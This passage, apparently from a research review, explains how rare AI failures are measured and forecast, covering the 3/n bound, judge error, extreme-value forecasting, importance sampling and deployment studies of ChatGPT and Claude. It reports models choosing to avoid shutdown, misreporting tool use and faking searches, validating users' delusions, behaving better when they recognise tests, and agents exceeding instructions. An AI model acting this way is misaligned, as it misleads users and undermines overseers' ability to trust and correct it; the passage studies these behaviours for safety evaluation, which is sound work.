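| Replacement whose errors change in kind | 2 | 14 | 88% |

Users would find the mistakes of both replacements subtler, and subtle errors make up a similar share of each one's errors. Only the number of subtle errors clearly distinguishes the two. The first replacement is better in every respect, while the second makes hard-to-catch errors in some cases where the earlier model made obvious errors, or where it answered correctly or evasively.

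Most of the evidence on false statements doesn't show that errors that are harder to notice become more common. With web search, GPT-5.2 Thinking misreported sources about as often as without it, and Opus 4.5 did so half as often. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer unsupported claims at both the start and the end of their answers. The clearest evidence that errors become harder to notice comes from training. Preference training on an imperfect reward made wrong answers more persuasive. When training or scale turns an evasive answer into a confident error, the user also loses a warning that the answer may be unreliable.

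To settle this, researchers would have to run the double check described earlier on successive models' answers to the same questions, first at an ordinary reader's speed and then against the sources, without telling the checkers which model wrote each answer. If the errors that only the second check finds become more common from one model to the next, the errors have changed in kind. Fan and colleagues' figures come closest to this test, but they separate the kinds of failure for only two models of similar age, with and without search, so they can't show a trend between generations.

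Such a study should count errors per answer as well as per claim. When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on the legal questions, the share of failed claims fell from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the replies contained more claims that the judge could check, so the number of failed claims in the sample rose by about a fifth.

The number of errors that users miss also depends on how carefully they check. If a model is wrong in 20 of every 100 answers and a wary user catches 15 of those errors, the user misses five. If its successor is wrong in only eight, but the user has grown used to correct answers and catches just two, the user misses six, even if the errors are no subtler than before.

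## How are very rare failures estimated, and do they fall with the common ones?

Checking a sample of answers against their sources can reveal errors that readers overlook, but some failures are too rare to find this way. If a chatbot tells one in 200,000 people who ask about diabetes to stop taking insulin, a developer who tests it on 2,000 diabetes questions has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once.

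### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model fails on each question with probability p, independently of the other questions. It passes all n questions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an OpenAI study of 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

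| Questions passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |

The bound holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones. Comparing two models takes even more data. A drop from 24 failures to 12 is barely statistically significant, so to show that a failure rate of one in 100,000 has halved, a tester would have to check about 2.4 million replies from each model.

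A test can show a failure rate of 0.0% for several models in a row while their failure rate in real use rises and falls. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test built from prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test's extremism prompts. In real conversations, a judge model flagged extremist content in 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, respectively.

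Noticing a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour after ten appearances. With about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only new kinds that occur at a rate above about 0.003%. The 3/n rule alone would have given a limit of 0.0004%. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million (the chance is about 10%).

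### When the judge errs more often than the model

A judge model has to grade samples this large, and its own errors can swamp a rare failure. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p,

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Here is the result for a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies:

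| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.09% |
| 0.05% | 0.045% | 1.00% | 1.04% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

A developer who halved the true rate would see the measured rate fall by about 4% because of the judge's errors, and might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped. Detecting the halving would take about 430,000 replies from each model with this judge, compared with about 24,000 with a perfect one.

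One can solve the formula for p, but the answer depends heavily on the judge's exact error rates. A developer who believed the false-alarm rate was 1% when it was 0.9% would estimate p at 0.1% when it was 0.21%. Checking every flagged reply a second time works better. If a second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the measured rate would fall from 0.091% to 0.051% when the true rate halved. But language models tend to make the same errors, so a second model would help less, and a person checking the flagged replies would probably help more.

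### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may want to know what will happen over a million queries after testing only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict the worst result over many more queries than were sampled. In contrast, the expected maximum used in toxicity research and the worst-of-k score used in medicine take the worst of the sampled outputs.

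The method relies on the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a safe reply once might produce a harmful one in 1% of attempts. Jones and colleagues call this figure the query's elicitation probability, p, and use it as follows:

1. Measure p for every query in the test set, either by asking each one many times or by reading the probability of a particular output from the model.
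2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line in step 3 is straight. In practice, −ln p then shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

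| Worst query in | Probability of a harmful reply to that query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |

No query in the test produced harmful output more than 1% of the time, but among 100,000 users, one user would probably send a query that produces harmful output about one time in eight.

Most of the experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, which are attempts at misuse. On these, the forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

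In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

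An error of a factor of 11 is good for an event that the test never saw, but it is too large to show whether a new model is twice as safe as the old one. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same mixture as the test queries, so its forecasts don't apply to queries that come from new uses of a model. Because the fit uses only ten points, one unusual query can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and extending the line from a thousand queries to billions would go far beyond that range.

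### Probabilities too small to sample

If a failure is rare enough, even the ten worst test queries may never produce it, which leaves no data to extrapolate from. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate the probability of a simple rare event, a model choosing one particular token as its next output. They used models with one, two and four layers, far fewer than current models have. The inputs were strings of random tokens, for example capital letters following "She screamed:".

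To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of input. They then picked tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always estimate the probability as zero.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution skewed towards those likely to trigger the event, then corrects for the skew. Each input x that triggers the event is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the skewed one. Suppose the skewed distribution makes each triggering input 100,000 times more likely. If 100 of 1,000 draws trigger the event, each of those 100 has a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimated rate is 100 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

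Wu and Hilton built the skewed distribution in two ways. The first method uses the model's gradients, which measure how much each input token pushes the model towards the target, and treats every position separately. The second method changes the input one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on such combinations.

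Importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that triggers the event. The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need one. For each input, it records the model's internal numbers, called activations, just before the output and splits them into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations, as many as the brute-force search used. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target.

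Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton still favour further work on activations, because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is practically impossible to find. For example, no known method can find an input that gives a chosen output of a good cryptographic hash function, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

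Their scoring punishes estimates that are too low. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real deployment. They propose a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

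They also found that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. It mixes the two parts freely, which assumes they are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Their own method splits the event into steps. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion, and no single step is hard to measure. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, this method performed better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method could perform better because it tends to overestimate.

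This work is still far from estimating how often a chatbot gives bad advice, because a harmful reply is hundreds of tokens long and real users do not type random strings. Wu and Hilton suggest using a judge model to decide whether an output counts as a complex failure, but that would bring back the judge's false alarms, which matter most when the failure is rare.

### Severe failures in real conversations

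The most direct evidence on rare failures comes from companies that can read their own users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations irrelevant to these risks, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Failures in the remaining conversations are therefore close to unprompted. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic is a mild distortion of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is a severe one.

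| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

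The risk was highest in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health had a moderate or severe potential to distort reality, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. Outright invention was rare. The most common distortion was validating what the user already believed, so the severe cases here look like an extreme form of sycophancy.

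Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. This is a loose check on the severe category, since a moderate conversation rated severe would count as agreement. However, the judge's false-alarm rate for severe distortion can't be much above 0.076%, or the measured rate would be higher. The measurement also missed some cases, because the screening step kept just under 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, and users who later regretted following advice may never have told Claude.

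Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase was spread over months. It also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of it.

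This trend is weak evidence that the models got worse. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models alone could even produce the trend. If fewer people complain about broken code, conversations about relationships will make up a larger share of the ratings.

### Rate and count

Sharma and colleagues also applied these rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those conversations would have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These are Claude's rates, and rates probably differ between companies.

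The number of users can grow faster than the failure rate falls. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, and Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million by 2025. If average use per person stayed the same, the failure rate would have had to fall eightfold to keep the number of failures level. At 1.2 billion users, it would have to fall twelvefold from its 2023 level.

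Users and developers can reasonably care about different figures. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a rash needs to know only the failure rate, but a hospital that treats people who got bad advice is affected by the total number of failures.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues' study is the best public record of how rare failures change between model generations. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive reasoning models, released between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business accounts and users who did not let OpenAI use their data. The study used a GPT-5 judge to check each model's replies for the same kinds of prohibited content.

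| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
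| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, three of the nine rates fell and six rose. The total of all nine rose from about 195 to 274 per 100,000, though a reply that broke two rules would count twice.

The table counts both unprompted failures and failures in reply to users who were trying to get prohibited content, so a change in what users ask for would change the rates even if the model stayed the same. During the period, OpenAI also updated the instructions it gives the models. For a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and the next. The smallest figures rest on few cases. The 0.1 for extremism is one reply in a million, and GPT-5.4's 3.7 for self-harm comes from about 26 replies.

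In the same study, replies that misreported the use of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replies with fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322. False claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8. Of the 20 behaviours tracked, 13 became more common and seven less common, although a few of the rises were too small to be meaningful.

The study's main purpose was to predict such changes before a release. The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, kept everything up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded it. Where the real rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts, about the same as chance. Much of what developers publish about prohibited content comes from tests that use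 similarly difficult prompts, so a better score on them is weak evidence that users will see fewer failures.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not reliably better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace the largest errors mostly to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can fix.

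Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than most safety tests are. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would fail less often in the test than in use.

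### Agents that exceed their instructions

Rare failures matter more when a model can act. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might delete files outside the folder it was told to tidy, or send an email it was only asked to draft. None of the 20 behaviours in the ChatGPT study covers actions beyond what the user requested, and chat transcripts seldom show the damage such actions do.

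Such actions are also hard to estimate before release. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased model on live systems can cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the imitation a copy of the code from the time of the session, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could not tell them apart. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

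Outside researchers have much less data to work with. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ChatGPT forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat predictions were off by about threefold on average for the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Public chat data is therefore of some use for estimating how often chatbots misbehave, but of very little use for agents.

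### Do common and severe failures move together?

If one underlying quality made a model more or less safe in general, developers could estimate its rate of rare failures from its everyday errors. Sheahan and Carroll found a result that seems to support this. They had models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception. For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

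The researchers offer two explanations. The same general tendency may drive both everyday and serious misbehaviour. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both tests measure the same common failures and their agreement is little evidence about severe ones. A third possibility is that both scores improve with release date, which would make them rank models alike even if they were otherwise unrelated. The researchers also had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates. Replacing the judge with o3 gave almost the same ranking of the models, so the choice of OpenAI judge probably doesn't matter much.

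The ChatGPT rates give less reason to expect rare failures to fall with common ones. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, flagged sexual content, the most common category, fell by about a quarter, while hate more than tripled and sexual content involving minors nearly quadrupled. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, harassment rose slightly, extremism rose more than fivefold, and self-harm fell. The change in the most common failure did not predict the changes in the rarer ones.

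An older, related question is whether safety improves by itself as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured how closely the scores of dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks followed their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The paper adds that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, because a very noisy test would also have a low correlation.

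More recent results are also mixed. Scale removes many errors about well-known facts, but guessing and flattery depend more on how a developer trains the model. Severe failures caused by a lack of knowledge should therefore become rarer with scale, while those caused by a tendency to please users, as in many of the Claude conversations, may not.

### Errors that training can correct

In 2021 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions matters little, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. This applies to an assistant that sometimes gives the wrong opening time for a museum. Developers can collect such mistakes and train on them, as long as they do so before much harm builds up.

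In a high-stakes setting, even one failure is too many, and correcting the model afterwards is too late. Wu and Hilton explain that more ordinary training does not solve this, because a model may handle far more inputs in use than in training, and training does little to lower the probability of a failure that never occurred in it. If a model trained on 10 million conversations without one catastrophic reply, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate as high as one in about 3.3 million. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be up to 30 catastrophic replies a day. Inputs that were rare in training may also become common after release.

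Some failures fall between the two. One flattering reply to a man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him does little damage, but thousands of such replies to people in the same state may do a great deal. In principle, continued training can correct this if the feedback marks the replies as mistakes, but users often don't mark them that way. The failure can then survive training even though it is low-stakes, frequent and visible in the data. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. They also had a model like those that score replies in Claude's training choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. Its choices neither reduced nor noticeably increased the share of replies with this fault.

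The measured rates are also far higher than a high-stakes setting allows. For a 99% chance of no failures in a day of 100 million conversations, the failure rate must be no higher than about one in 10 billion. The lowest rate for GPT-5.4 in the table of prohibited content is 3.7 in 100,000. Even if every new generation halved that rate, reaching one in 10 billion would take more than 18 generations. Over the four models measured, rates rose about as often as they fell. Most of these failures are not catastrophes, and the rate of catastrophes would probably start much lower. But nobody can measure a rate that low by counting failures, so a developer would have to estimate it.

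Wu and Hilton suggest also using such an estimate in training, by adjusting the model to lower the estimated probability of the bad outcome. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do. Training with activation extrapolation would be new, because it could lower the probability of a failure that nobody had managed to trigger. The result would depend on the estimate's accuracy. For example, if the method wrongly assumes that two parts of the model's activity are independent, training could lower the estimated probability without lowering the real one.
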